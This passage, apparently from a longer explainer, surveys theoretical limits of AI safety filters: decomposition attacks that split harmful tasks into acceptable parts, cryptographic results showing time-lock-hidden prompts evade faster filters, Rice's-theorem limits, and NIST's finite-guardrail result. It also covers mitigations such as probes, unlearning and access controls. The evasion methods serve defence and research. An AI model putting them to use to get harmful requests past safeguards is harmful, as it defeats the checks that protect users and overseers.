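A conversation history also has limits. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of single requests cannot solve the problem when every part of a harmful task is acceptable by itself. When attackers can also keep trying, the service needs something more, such as a reliable way to link requests from the same person. None of the ten defences they tested stopped these attacks while refusing 1% or fewer of comparable harmless requests. Verified accounts would also help, because they make it harder for one person to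 appear as many.

### Prompts that a weaker filter cannot read in time

In the cases so far, the prompt lacks information that the filter needs. A prompt can also contain this information in a form that takes more computation to recover than the filter has available. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such prompts can defeat every filter that is much faster than the model it guards.

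Their main theorem is that, for any program that writes a wide variety of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a second program whose prompts make that model respond harmfully, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart. This holds even if the filter's developers can query the model during training, but it assumes that the filter cannot inspect the model's internals. The filter's recall on these harmful prompts is practically the same as its false positive rate on the harmless ones, so if it passes 99.9% of the harmless prompts, it also passes about 99.9% of the harmful ones.

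The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time, even with many processors. Ball and colleagues prove further results under other assumptions:

| Filters covered | Condition | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters much faster than the model | none | time-lock puzzles |
| All efficient prompt filters | the attacker and the model share a secret key | one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
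| All efficient prompt filters | the model has a public key that the attacker uses | public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt |
| All efficient output filters, even slower than the model | the harm of a response is hard to judge | time-lock puzzles |

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of cryptography depends on similar ones. Researchers have based time-lock puzzles on several mathematical problems, so solving one of these problems would not necessarily invalidate the main theorem.

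The last row also applies to exchange classifiers, because the output filter in that theorem takes both the prompt and the response as input. Ball and colleagues give an example of harm that is hard to judge: a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of customer. A filter that judges the whole exchange has more information, but it can still be wrong.

The theorem proves that filtering fails for some model, not for every model. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that an outside body imposing a filter without access to a model's internals needs one that works for any model. This is a good reason for regulators to be cautious, but a weaker one for an operator that protects one model and knows how it was trained.

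The final version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) names one-way functions as well as time-lock puzzles as assumptions of its main theorem. It stresses that real guards, such as Llama Guard 4, are much weaker than the models they protect. The main theorem would not cover a guard as powerful as the model, but such a guard would be expensive, and its developers would have to make sure that it was safe too.

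Activation probes also fall outside the theorem, because they use the model's own computation. If the model has to compute something before it can respond harmfully, the result may show up in its activations. The theorem leaves open whether a probe would detect it.

### Judging what a program means

An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), identifies a different limit, which affects filters that have to judge what a program does. The limit follows from Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort all programs into those that do something forbidden and those that don't.

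Many individual programs are still easy to judge. Anyone who knows the programming language can see that the short script from (c), without its condition, deletes every file in the folder. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to prompts of limited length. They still consider it relevant because detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too, especially when its developers try to hide what it does.

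Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter that reads only the output cannot reliably judge its meaning without information about how the recipient will interpret it. The proof doesn't cover systems that also read the prompt, which is another reason to use exchange classifiers. But they warn that even these classifiers can miss harmful content that someone assembles from individually acceptable answers. That person must already know how to combine the answers, so the risk varies with the task. They recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem and using access controls and monitoring alongside classifiers.

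### Why an escape route does not make a filter useless

According to a June 2026 news release from NIST, the US standards institute, its scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible adversarial prompt. A developer can add a rule for each prompt that gets through, but some other prompt will always get past the expanded set.

Such a proof shows that an escaping prompt exists, but not how common such prompts are or how long it takes to find one. A filter could stop 95% of the attacks it receives and still have infinitely many prompts that would escape it. In Anthropic's tests, even people trying to defeat the older system rarely succeeded. The theorems rule out a guarantee against every prompt, but a filter could still make misuse much slower and more expensive.

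Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is for finding an attack to require more resources than attackers have. By that standard, the time needed to find a jailbreak is as informative as a filter's recall.

### Limiting what the model can do

Developers can also reduce the harm from a missed prompt by limiting what the model knows. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge cannot reveal it, however well someone hides the request. One method, unlearning, is meant to remove such knowledge after training. Wybitul notes that it is hard to define what to remove and to avoid damaging other abilities, and that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without erasing it.

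Training a separate model without the sensitive knowledge is more reliable, but a company might need dozens of models for different groups of users. Wybitul therefore suggests a single model with a small module for each sensitive subject, an idea that remains theoretical. A module would switch on when a question required its knowledge, and the system would then check whether the user was authorised. Anyone who kept the module switched off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge.

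If a model can use tools, its permissions matter as much as its knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues propose access controls that distinguish trusted users and sources of text from untrusted ones. For the example policy, an operator could let the model delete files only on devices registered to the user. The model could not then delete anything on the neighbour's laptop, even if the filter passed (a), but it could still write a script for the user to run there.
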